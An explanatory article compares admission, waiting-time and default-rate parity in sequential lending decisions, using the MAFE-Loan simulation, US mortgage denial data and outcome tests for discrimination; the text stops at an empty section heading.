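# Admission parity, waiting-time parity and default-rate parity in sequential decision systems

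## The loan pipeline and the three rates compared

Group fairness is one way to assess whether a decision procedure treats people equally. An analyst divides a population by a protected trait such as race or sex, computes the same statistic for each group, and checks whether the results match. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) calls it the dominant approach. Its main rival, individual fairness, requires that similar individuals get similar treatment. Most of the research concerns a single decision, such as whether a bank approves a loan or a college admits a student. But many institutions decide about the same person several times. A lender approves an application, pays out the money after a delay, and learns only later whether the borrower repays. Two groups can have equal results at one of these stages and unequal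 results at the next.

Each stage of such a system has its own parity criterion. Admission parity holds when the share of applicants approved is the same in each group. Waiting-time parity holds when the average time between approval and receipt of the good is the same. Default-rate parity holds when the share of ended loans that ended in default is the same. For each criterion, the disparity is the absolute difference between two groups' rates, so zero means parity.

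Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, distinguish systems whose decisions change the population from systems whose decisions don't. Lending changes the population because a default damages the borrower's credit record, which becomes part of their next application.

### One applicant's path

*MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAFE-Loan, a simulated bank that yields all three disparities from the same run. MAFE stands for "multi-agent fair environment". The agents are programs that represent the bank's departments, and each controls one decision point, a stage at which the bank can act. MAFE-Loan has companion simulations for health care and higher education. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists a revised version of the paper.

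At each time step, the bank draws a sample of applicants from a pool and considers them for loans. A logistic regression model turns each applicant's financial record into a qualification score between 0 and 1, which stands in for the chance of repayment. The Admissions Agent sets a cut-off, and the bank approves everyone above it. Under this threshold rule, the agent can use one uniform threshold for all groups or a separate one for each. Applicants who fall short return to the pool and may be drawn again later.

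An applicant who clears the cut-off joins a queue at the next step. The bank can pay out only a fixed number of loans per step, a cap that Lazri and colleagues added to model limited staff. The Disbursement Agent scores and ranks everyone in the queue, then funds people from the top down until it reaches the cap. It ranks the queue again at every step, so someone near the front at one step can be further back at the next.

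Once she has the money, she owes an instalment at each step. The bank sets it so that full payment every time would clear the loan exactly at maturity:

instalment = rB / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here B is the current balance, r the interest rate per step and n the number of steps left. On a balance of $10,000 at 1% per step with 36 steps left, the instalment is about $332. The simulated borrower pays a share of the instalment, which a second model predicts from her record, plus a little random noise. A borrower whose share is 0.85 pays $282 and is 15% behind. A borrower defaults once she has been more than 10% behind on her requested payments for at least two consecutive steps.

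Before that happens, the Debt Management Agent can offer debt relief by cutting instalments by a percentage, which can be the same for all borrowers or different for each group. Lazri and colleagues report that relief improves borrowers' qualification scores in the simulation, but their payment equation does not show how. In that equation, the borrower pays a share of whatever instalment the bank asks for, and a smaller instalment does not by itself raise the share.

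When the loan ends, her record changes and she goes back into the pool. Repayment raises both ends of her FICO range by 100 points and default lowers them by 100, so one default undoes one repaid loan. FICO is a credit score widely used in the United States, on a scale from 300 to 850. The 100-point change is a modelling choice, and it is large, at nearly a fifth of the scale. In the published experiments, a run lasts up to 400 steps but stops early if the bank has lost more money than it has taken in.

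The simulated applicants are based on the records of LendingClub, a company that matched borrowers with investors. Lazri and colleagues used loans with starting balances between $1,000 and $40,000, so every simulated applicant derives from someone who got a loan. They also resampled the data to widen the gap in qualification scores between the majority and minority groups, because they wanted an environment with disparities worth correcting. Gaps measured in MAFE-Loan are therefore not estimates of the gaps at a real lender, but the simulation can show how the stages affect one another.

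The simulated agents also know each person's group, which real lenders in the United States mostly do not. The law bars lenders from collecting traits such as race and gender, so *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial-technology platform, had to infer them from applicants' names.

### Three rates with three denominators

For each group, Lazri and colleagues add up the counts over all time steps and then divide:

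- admission rate = number approved / number who applied
- average wait = total time steps waited by those funded / number funded
- default rate = number of defaults / number of ended loans

Invented figures for two groups show how the rates can come apart.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 300 / 500 = 60% | 0 |
| Average wait | 1,500 / 500 = 3 steps | 1,200 / 240 = 5 steps | 2 steps |
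| Default rate | 40 / 400 = 10% | 30 / 200 = 15% | 5 percentage points |

This bank satisfies admission parity but fails the other two criteria. These results are consistent because the denominators shrink from row to row, so each rate describes a different set of people. The admission rate includes everyone who applied, the average wait excludes applicants the bank rejected, and the default rate also excludes anyone whose loan is still running.

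The admission rate counts applications, so a woman whom the bank rejects four times and approves on her fifth try adds five to the denominator and one to the numerator. The average wait excludes anyone still in the queue when the run stops, including 60 of Group 2's 300 approved applicants in the table. A bank that left its slowest cases unfunded would therefore look faster than it was. Defaults are overrepresented among ended loans, at least early in a run, because a borrower can default within a couple of steps, while a borrower who pays on schedule needs the whole term to finish.

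The wait is also in different units from the other two, so an analyst has to put the three disparities on one scale before adding them. For one set of experiments, Lazri and colleagues divided the gap in average waits by the sum of the two averages, which in the table gives 2/8, or 0.25.

In real lending data, the sets of people can differ even more. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* used two files with no overlap, one of 79,251 loans funded in 2019 and one of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. An approval rate from the later file and a default rate from the earlier one would describe different people in different years. The application file also includes loans that the lender approved but the applicant declined. MAFE-Loan has no such cases because everyone it approves joins the queue.

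### The standard criteria for a single decision

Most of the fairness literature uses three quantities: a person's group A, the decision D (1 for approval), and the true outcome Y (1 for repayment). A group's base rate is the share of the group that would repay if the bank approved everyone in it. Differences in base rates make the criteria hard to satisfy together.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group, or P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). Admission parity is the same criterion applied to the pooled approvals and applications of a whole run. It does not use Y, so a bank can check it on the day it decides.

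Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among those who would repay: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) as a replacement for demographic parity, with lending as their main example. None of the three rates in MAFE-Loan corresponds to it. A lender would have trouble computing it because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and counting a person as in default if they had failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days. A credit bureau can record such a default regardless of which lender made the loan.

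Hardt and colleagues define default very differently from MAFE-Loan, so the two sets of default rates are not directly comparable. The choice of definition has a large effect on the rate. At a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for loans on the best terms, Hardt and colleagues put the rate of default on any account at 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

Predictive parity comes closest to default-rate parity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as equal shares of good outcomes among those who received a positive decision, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). For a threshold rule in lending, this means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, measures departures from predictive parity as an absolute difference, like the disparities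 above. It calls the criterion "sufficiency", a name other authors reserve for a stricter condition that also covers rejected applicants. Once every approved loan has run its course, each group's default rate is 100% minus its repayment rate, so groups with equal repayment rates also have equal default rates.

The match is still only approximate in a pipeline. Predictive parity covers everyone approved, while the default rate covers only loans that have ended. More important, the one-shot definition treats Y as a fact about the applicant that the bank tries to predict, but in MAFE-Loan the bank can change Y after approval by granting debt relief. Two banks with identical approval rules could therefore report different default disparities, and an auditor who judged the approval rule by the default rate would be wrong about at least one of them.

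*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compared the main families of criteria and judged "separation" the most suitable for loans, ahead of demographic parity and predictive parity. Separation, also known as equalized odds, requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, as equal opportunity does, and also among those who would default. *The more the merrier* passes on the same recommendation, on the grounds that equal overall approval rates ignore differences in repayment and that a default hurts the client more than the institution. The argument has force, but separation, like equal opportunity, depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the bank cannot observe. Admission and default rates are more practical because a bank can compute both from its own books.

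### Waiting time

Waiting time has no counterpart among these criteria. Grazioso and colleagues derive the standard families from relations among group, true outcome and prediction, and time is not one of the variables. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of those three variables. Suppose two banks approve the same people and see the same repayments, but one pays everyone the next day and the other holds back one group's money for three months. Every oblivious criterion gives both banks the same result.

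Research on queues does measure waiting-time parity. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) simulates an emergency department with two patient groups over a 12-hour day and uses parity of mean waiting times as one of its fairness metrics. Equal means can hide a few very long waits in one group, so the experiment also compares the groups' 90th-percentile waits and the average of the longest tenth of waits in each group. It also treats unfinished waits differently from MAFE-Loan, counting the time that patients who give up spend in the department before leaving.

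## What admission parity measures and what approval data show

Suppose a bank scores each applicant's chance of repaying and uses one cut-off for everyone. It will approve two groups at different rates if a larger share of one group scores above the cut-off.

| Score | Group 1 applicants | Group 2 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

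With a uniform threshold of 0.75, the bank approves 60% of Group 1 and 35% of Group 2. It treats any two people with the same score alike, so the 25-percentage-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the groups' score distributions. No other single threshold closes the gap unless it approves everyone or no one.

Group-specific thresholds can produce admission parity. If the bank keeps the cut-off at 0.75 for Group 1 and lowers it to 0.65 for Group 2, it approves 60 people from each group, but defaults in Group 2 rise. The 25 people in Group 2 who score 0.7 now get loans, while the 20 people in Group 1 with the same score do not. The bank could also reach parity by approving fewer people from Group 1, so parity does not determine how many people get loans. Lazri and colleagues let the Admissions Agent in MAFE-Loan reset its cut-offs at every time step. A real lender that set cut-offs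 by race would face legal problems under anti-discrimination law.

### Arguments for and against equal approval rates

One argument for admission parity is that a loan gives access to something people need, and that how a society distributes that access matters in itself. In early 2021, 74% of White households in the United States owned their homes, compared with 45% of Black households, according to *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Ky and Lim list redlining, which cut off credit for buying homes in certain areas, as one of the historical causes.

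Another argument is that scores reflect past disadvantage. A worker who loses a job to discrimination may miss debt payments, which lowers her credit score. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo 2024) gives this example and also mentions errors and noise in credit records. Better data can fix a noisy score, but even an accurate score can reflect an injustice, because the worker who lost her job may really be less able to repay. Admission parity still helps her because it does not depend on repayment.

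Hardt and colleagues showed that an auditor who sees only each person's group, score and outcome can't always tell which kind of score a bank is using. They compared a score that draws on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home, with a score that draws only on wealth, which affects repayment directly but differs between groups. They constructed versions of the two cases in which group, score and outcome had the same joint distribution.

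The main objection to admission parity is that it ignores ability to repay. A bank could choose carefully in Group 1, approve the same share of Group 2 by lottery, and satisfy the criterion. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without ill will when a bank has little data on one group. The criterion can also rule out perfect decisions. Suppose 80% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 would repay, and the bank knew exactly who they were. Lending only to those people would produce a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. To remove it, the bank would have to reject people who would repay or lend to people who would default.

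Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, avoids both problems. The bank with perfect knowledge satisfies it by approving every future repayer in each group. A lottery in one group and careful selection in the other would generally violate it. A uniform threshold does not guarantee equal opportunity, however. In the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied, a race-blind cut-off made it much harder for Black non-defaulters to qualify than for White non-defaulters, and demographic parity reversed that gap.

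Hardt and colleagues also estimated what each rule would cost a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. The lender kept 99.3% of the highest possible profit with a race-blind cut-off, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The ranking is more informative than the exact figures, because the calculation counts defaults on any account, not just on the new loan.

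Equal opportunity also gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions. A lender that predicts repayment badly for a small group can turn most of that group away if profit is its only goal. Under equal opportunity, it has to approve good and bad risks from that group together, so it bears the cost of its poor predictions. None of this answers the argument from past disadvantage, because equal opportunity does nothing for someone whom earlier discrimination has left unable to repay.

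### Denial gaps in US mortgages

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), most US mortgage lenders report each application along with the applicant's race and the outcome. Since 2018 larger lenders have also had to report credit scores, which regulators and their researchers can see but the public can't.

Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential files for 2018 and 2019. Their main sample had nearly 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate purchase and refinance loans. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of 9 points before rounding. Every application had also gone through automated underwriting software from government-backed mortgage institutions. This software recommends for or against a loan and cannot use race or neighbourhood. If lenders had followed its recommendation in every case, the gap would still have been about 9 points.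 The uniform threshold produces this gap because Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average and their debts were higher relative to income.

The researchers then compared increasingly similar applicants. The Black–White gap fell to 4.3 points among applicants with the same software recommendation, and to 2 points when the researchers also accounted for credit score, debt, income, loan size, county, month and lender. The remaining gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were 1 and 1.4 points. A well-known study of the early 1990s, with similarly detailed controls, had found gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

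After controls, Ky and Lim found a Black–White gap in denial rates of 2.9 percentage points in 6.1 million applications from 2018 to 2020. Their raw rates were much lower, at 7.4% for Black applicants and 3.0% for White applicants, and the controls removed only about a third of the gap. That is probably because they had already excluded the riskiest applicants, including anyone with a credit score below 620. They also excluded loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the main programme for buyers with small down payments and lower credit scores.

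Estimates are much larger when researchers lack credit scores. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) used public records of more than 30 million purchase applications from 2018 to 2024 and found a gap of 7.8 points after accounting for the lender and the applicant's recorded finances. Those factors explained at most 41% of the raw difference. Bhutta and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 7 to 10 points, also made without credit scores. The studies therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers.

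Whether the last 2 or 3 points reflect discrimination is harder to settle. Bhutta and colleagues found that the race-blind software recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than against White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The software must have been responding to risks, such as low cash reserves, that were missing from the researchers' data. The researchers also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often each denied comparable White applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63), while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. This suggests that strict standards explain at least part of those 2 or 3 points.

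*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, by contrast, reports gaps in access between minority borrowers and otherwise identical White borrowers who dealt with the same loan officer at the same bank, and smaller gaps where lenders used automated underwriting. Bhutta and colleagues looked for a similar effect at online lenders, which rely less on human judgement, but found unexplained gaps at least as large as at other lenders.

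The raw gap of 9 points is the relevant figure for admission parity. Researchers use the 2-point figure to test whether lenders treat similar applicants differently because of race. They calculate it by holding credit scores constant, but many supporters of admission parity distrust credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the differences in risk at least partly to discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, and do not claim that the other 7 points are fair.

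Local figures show that raw gaps in denial rates closely follow applicants' finances. Zillow's *Black-White Mortgage Denial Gaps are Widest Where Applicants are Most Financially Stretched* lists denial rates for conventional home-purchase loans in 49 large metropolitan areas in 2025. In New Orleans, lenders denied 40.2% of Black applicants and 8.7% of White applicants. The median Black applicant there earned $70,000 and the median White applicant $126,000, and Black applicants were more than four times as likely to have debt payments above half their income. In Salt Lake City, equal shares of the two groups had debt payments above that level, incomes were closer, and the denial gap was 3.9 percentage points. The analysis is descriptive, so it does not rule out other causes.

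### Who counts as an applicant

An approval rate also depends on who applies. Suppose 100 people from a group want a loan and the bank would approve 50 of them. If a loan officer talks 20 of the other 50 out of applying, the approval rate rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though the bank approves the same number of loans.

To look for this kind of discouragement, Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of formal applications with the number of credit checks mortgage lenders had run. At a given credit score, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than White borrowers to go on to apply, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less likely. They concluded that lenders were not discouraging minority borrowers on a large scale. But the data covered people who already had a mortgage, so the test could not detect discouraged first-time buyers. It also misses people who never contact a lender. In a 2019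 survey the paper cites, Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as White respondents to fear that a lender would turn them down. NCRC (2026), a US coalition that campaigns for fair lending, adds that high prices and interest rates now keep many would-be buyers from applying, which leaves a wealthier pool of applicants.

Analysts can also narrow the denominator on purpose. The Urban Institute, a think tank, divides denials by the number of applicants with weaker credit instead of by all applicants. This lowers the ratio of the Black denial rate to the White rate from 2 to 1.2, according to National Mortgage News' *HMDA denials don't tell the whole story about mortgage discrimination*. The adjustment removes much of the difference in credit between the groups, so the result is closer to a risk-adjusted gap than to a measure of admission parity.

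Other applicants leave before the lender decides. Of about 10.3 million applications in the 2018 HMDA data, around 2 million ended this way, either because the applicant withdrew or because the lender closed the file as incomplete, as MReport, a mortgage trade magazine, noted. Bhutta and colleagues and Ky and Lim both excluded such cases. An invented example shows what that can hide:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
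|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Left before a decision | 20 | 36 |
| Approved | 60 | 48 |
| Denied | 20 | 16 |
| Approved, as a share of decisions | 75% | 75% |
| Approved, as a share of applications | 60% | 48% |

Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, measured these exits directly. They analysed more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and separated four ways in which an application can end without a loan. With controls for applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood, they estimated how much more likely each outcome was for Black borrowers than for White borrowers:

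- incomplete application: 41%
- withdrawal by the applicant: 13%
- denial by the lender: 78%
- refusal of an approved loan by the applicant: 25%

Overall, Black borrowers had 61% higher odds of ending up without financing. These figures come from logistic regressions, which compare odds, so they look larger than gaps in percentage points. If lenders deny 8% of White applicants, for example, 78% higher odds mean a denial rate of about 13.4%, a gap of 5.4 points.

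Lenders may be partly responsible for some of the early exits. Meehan and Park found that Black applicants were more likely to withdraw when they applied to small lenders, and that FHA loans were associated with fewer incomplete applications among Black borrowers. They suggest that customer service and paperwork play a role. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often attributed their unexplained denials of minority applicants to incomplete applications or unverified information, and also found evidence of poorer service to minority borrowers. A bank that gave one group less help with its forms could lose those applicants before deciding whether to approve them.

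One remedy is to count funded loans instead of approvals. *Racial/Ethnic inequality & contemporary disparities in mortgage lending* does so because discrimination can occur at any stage. According to iEmergent, a mortgage-data company, about 40% of applications from White borrowers and more than 50% of those from Black borrowers did not lead to a funded loan in 2025. But this measure also counts as failures the applicants who found a better offer elsewhere, which is no fault of the lender.

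Repeat applications also distort the approval rate. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 people in each group on their first try. Group 1's rejected applicants give up. All 40 from Group 2 apply twice more, and 10 of them succeed on the last attempt. The bank has approved 70 people from Group 2 and 60 from Group 1. But Group 2 has submitted 180 applications, so its approval rate is 39%, compared with 60% for Group 1. The same distortion can arise in MAFE-Loan, but discouragement and withdrawal cannot, because the bank draws its applicants itself.

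### One vacancy and many applicants

So far, the bank could approve any number of people. When places are scarce, one group can still get almost all of them even if approval rates are equal. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan, 2021) studies an institution that considers applicants one at a time and stops once it has filled its places.

Take a single vacancy. Suppose 80% of applicants come from Group 1 and 20% from Group 2, and the institution accepts 10% of the people it considers from each group. The first applicant has an 8% chance of being an accepted member of Group 1 and a 2% chance of being an accepted member of Group 2. Otherwise, with a chance of 90%, the search goes on to the next applicant and the same odds apply. The chance that Group 1 gets the place is therefore

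0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.9² × 0.08 + … = 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 80%

More generally, a group's chance of getting the place is proportional to its share of applicants times its acceptance rate. When the acceptance rates are equal, only the shares matter. With several places, the smaller group can easily get none. Khalili and colleagues give the example of 100 qualified applicants for three places, 90 from one group and 10 from the other. If the institution chose at random, the larger group would take all three about 73% of the time.

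Khalili and colleagues propose a different criterion, equal selection, which requires each place to be equally likely to go to a qualified member of either group. If everyone the institution accepts is qualified, it could meet this criterion in the one-vacancy example by accepting 5% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, since 0.8 × 5% equals 0.2 × 20%. The acceptance rates would then differ by 15 percentage points, violating admission parity, and an applicant from Group 2 would be four times as likely as one from Group 1 to be accepted when their turn comes. They defend equal selection as a way to increase diversity among the people selected. Someone who cares more about each applicant's chances could reasonably prefer admission parity.

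Another test applied the criteria to credit scores for White and Black people, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black people made up 12% of the sample. The goal was to fill one place with someone who would not default. When approval rates could differ by one percentage point and there was no time limit, the best rule under admission parity was to wait for a score of 99.5. Under that rule, a qualified Black applicant had no chance of getting the place. A one-point tolerance is a weak constraint when an institution accepts very few applicants, because the institution can reject a whole group and stay within the limit.

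The result was less extreme when Khalili and colleagues used a more realistic condition, requiring at least an even chance of filling the place within 100 applicants. With the one-point tolerance, a qualified Black applicant got the place 1.3% of the time. With a tolerance of a tenth of a point, the figure was 11.5%, close to the 12% expected from Black people's share of the sample. Equal selection raised the figure to 48.3%, with cut-offs of 98 for White applicants and 65 for Black applicants. The chance that the person selected would not default fell only from 98.8% to 96.6%.

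Khalili and colleagues apply their model to hiring, awards and rolling college admissions, but exclude credit cards because an issuer can approve as many people as it likes. MAFE-Loan falls between these cases because it caps payouts, so borrowers do compete, but only after approval.

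## What default rates reveal about lending decisions

Approval rates alone cannot show whether a bank held two groups to the same standard, because the groups may differ in risk. Default rates may avoid this problem. If a bank lends to women only when they are exceptionally safe borrowers, the women it approves should default less often than the men. This is the outcome test, which economists associate with Gary Becker. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) explained that he treated prejudice as a taste that can outweigh money. A bank with such a taste turns down profitable loans to the group it dislikes, so the loans it does make to that group should be unusually good. Yinger, in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination*, quotes a 1993 magazine column in which Becker applied this reasoning to mortgages and expected discriminatory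 banks to have lower default rates on loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers.

The R Street Institute argues in *Consider default rates when assessing claims of disparate impact* that a lender's approval rates were "appropriate and fair" if the groups' default rates match after adjusting for risk.

### The marginal borrower and the average borrower

Becker's reasoning concerns the marginal applicant, the riskiest person the bank will still accept, whereas default data describe the average borrower. In the earlier example, two groups of 100 applicants had different approval rates under a uniform threshold. At scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, Group 1 has 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 people, and Group 2 has 15, 20, 25, 20 and 20. The example assumes the scores are exactly right, so 90% of people who score 0.9 repay, 80% of those who score 0.8 repay, and so on.

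| | Group 1, cut-off 0.55 | Group 2, cut-off 0.55 | Group 2, cut-off 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Defaults | 19 | 21 | 13 |
| Average default rate | 21.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Default rate at the lowest approved score | 40% | 40% | 30% |

With a uniform threshold of 0.55, the marginal borrowers in both groups score 0.6 and default 40% of the time. The groups' average default rates still differ by about 5 percentage points, because more of Group 2's borrowers score near the cut-off. Someone who applied the outcome test to these averages would wrongly conclude that the bank was favouring Group 2. If the bank instead discriminates against Group 2 by raising its cut-off to 0.65, the average default rates come within 0.6 points of each other, so discrimination moves the bank closer to default-rate parity.

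Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that it produced misleading results. To address it, they used a statistical model that jointly estimates each group's cut-off and risk distribution.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a simpler remedy, which is to infer discrimination against a group only if it has a lower approval rate and its borrowers repay more often. Under a single cut-off, the group with the lower base rate of repayment should have fewer approvals and worse repayment among those approved. A group with fewer approvals and better repayment must therefore have faced a higher cut-off.

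The proof's one assumption is that one group's share of the applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment rises. This assumption can fail when a lender can tell good risks from bad much more easily in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel constructed an example in which a lender applies the same 50% cut-off to both groups, without any discrimination, and one group has fewer approvals (38% against 50%) and better repayment (67% against 62%). They found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, bail and police searches.

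The combined test also misses some discrimination. It would not detect the double standard at the bank in the table, because Group 2 still defaults slightly more often than Group 1. It is also of little use for US mortgages, because Black applicants have lower approval rates and Black borrowers have higher default rates.

### The 1990s dispute over FHA mortgages

In 1992 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston reported that lenders denied minority applicants more often than White applicants with similar finances. According to Tootell, one of those economists, Becker and other critics thought that examining default rates would explain the difference. In *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996) applied this idea to almost 220,000 FHA-insured loans made between 1987 and 1989.

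They knew about infra-marginality, which earlier work by Peterson and by Ferguson and Peters had pointed out, so they did not rely on raw averages. In their model, a lender sees how creditworthy each applicant is, gives the best applicants conventional loans, gives the middle group FHA loans and rejects the rest. A prejudiced lender raises both cut-offs for Black applicants. Raising the upper cut-off moves some good Black borrowers into the FHA programme, and raising the lower one keeps the riskiest out. Both changes improve the pool of Black FHA borrowers, who should then default less than White FHA borrowers with the same recorded characteristics.

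Berkovec and colleagues found that 9.0% of Black borrowers and 4.3% of White borrowers with loans made in 1987 had defaulted by early 1993. After controls for the loan, the borrower and the neighbourhood, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained. The data lacked credit histories. The researchers estimated that this omission could have inflated the race effect by as much as 40%, which is too little to reverse it. They concluded that the results did not support a finding of widespread racial bias in mortgage lending.

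Two critiques appeared in the same issue of the journal. *Flaws in the Use of Loan Defaults To Test for Mortgage Lending* (Ross, 1996) pointed out that the test depends on traits the lender can see and the researcher can't. If Black applicants are weaker on those traits, a lender with a single standard will have more defaults among Black borrowers, and a moderately prejudiced lender could have equal default rates.

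Better data would not fix the test. If a researcher could record everything the lender knew, borrowers with identical records would default equally often regardless of the lender's cut-offs. In the table, people who score 0.8 default 20% of the time in both groups, whether the lender applies a single or a double standard. The R Street Institute's argument has the same problem, because fully adjusting for risk would remove the evidence of a double standard.

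Ross also considered risks that the lender can't see. Suppose, as Yinger does, that Black borrowers are less likely to have relatives who can help with a missed payment. A lender that notices the resulting defaults may demand better records from all Black applicants. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it is illegal. The stricter standard need not lower the Black default rate to the White one, because raising a cut-off by a given amount improves the average accepted borrower by less. In the table, raising Group 2's cut-off by 10 points improves its repayment rate by only 4.6 points. Berkovec and colleagues accepted that their results were compatible with statistical discrimination.

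Yinger also objected to how default was measured. The FHA data recorded foreclosures and cases in which borrowers gave up the house to avoid one. A lender can respond to missed payments with a new payment schedule or with foreclosure, so if it is more patient with White borrowers after approval, fewer of their loans will be recorded as defaults. Berkovec and colleagues had looked for signs that lenders foreclosed more quickly on Black borrowers. They reasoned that quicker foreclosure would make losses on those loans smaller, but the losses tended to be larger. Ross replied that bad luck after approval could also produce larger losses.

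The FHA default study could not rule out discrimination, as its critics said. Berkovec and colleagues noted that if minority applicants are riskier in ways the data omit, a default study will tend to understate discrimination, while an approval study will tend to overstate it.

### Looking for the margin in recent data

Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, matched the confidential HMDA files to payment records for 39.3 million loans. They counted a borrower as in default if she fell more than 90 days behind in the first two years. The default rate was 8.3% for Black borrowers, 5.5% for Hispanic borrowers, 2.3% for White borrowers and 1.8% for Asian borrowers. The gap between Black and White borrowers ranged from 3 to 12 percentage points over the years, and it widened sharply in the 2007–08 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.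 Swings this large support another of Ross's points, that events after approval may drive defaults more than anything a lender could have seen beforehand.

To find marginal borrowers, Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had filed two nearly identical applications and received one approval and one denial. HMDA files don't identify individuals, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair applications, and they estimate that 92% of the pairs came from the same person. Black and Hispanic borrowers in this group defaulted more often than White borrowers, which is the opposite of what would happen if lenders held them to a stricter standard. The researchers suggest that programmes to expand minority lending may have lowered the approval standard slightly, or that lenders' models understate Black applicants' risk.

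The method gets closer to the margin but doesn't quite reach it, because someone whom a strict lender rejects and a lenient one accepts may fall anywhere between the two cut-offs. A smaller version of the averaging problem therefore remains. A less favourable finding from the same data is that more than two-thirds of Black borrowers who applied more than once, got a loan and repaid it had been denied at least once, compared with about half of such White borrowers.

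Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used another statistical method to estimate default rates among marginal borrowers. The rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, close enough that the outcome test gave no evidence of prejudice.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* compares profits rather than defaults. A lender that matches each borrower's interest rate to their risk should earn about the same on every group, even if one group defaults more. The audited platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on men and 9.1% on women. By Becker's logic, Black borrowers and men received relatively cheap loans. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so caution about risk would have produced higher returns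 on their loans.

The probable cause was inaccurate risk scores. The auditors could not see the lender's own score, so they trained a model on the same inputs, without race or gender. This model underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. Adding race and gender corrected the errors, but fair lending law does not allow lenders to use them, and doing so would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points. The profit test can't assess approvals, because a lender that rejected Black applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price would pass.

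### Loans that are still running

All these comparisons need a rule for loans that have not finished. MAFE-Loan's default rate leaves them out. That makes defaults look too common early in a run, and it can also create a gap between two groups that are equally risky. Suppose a bank makes three-year loans, 10% of borrowers in each group default, and every default comes in the first year. Group 2 gained access to credit more recently, so more of its loans are new. The bank calculates its default rates at the end of year 3:

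| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made at the start of year 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Loans made at the start of year 3 | 100 | 150 |
| Defaults so far | 20 | 20 |
| Ended loans | 110 | 65 |
| Default rate among ended loans | 18.2% | 30.8% |

All the older loans have ended, but the only newer loans that have ended are the defaults. This creates a 12.6-point gap in default rates between two groups with the same risk, and both rates are far above the true 10%. A bank that had just expanded its lending to a minority group would appear to have lent to that group recklessly.

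Dividing by all loans made gives the correct 10% here only because every default comes early. In real data, it tends to make recent loans look too safe. In the FHA sample, 5.3% of the 1987 loans had defaulted by early 1993, compared with 2.4% of the 1989 loans. Berkovec and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the shorter time the later loans had been running. Elzayn and colleagues avoided both errors by giving every loan the same two-year window, but this meant ignoring later defaults and leaving out loans too new to have two years of records.

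### Applicants the bank rejected

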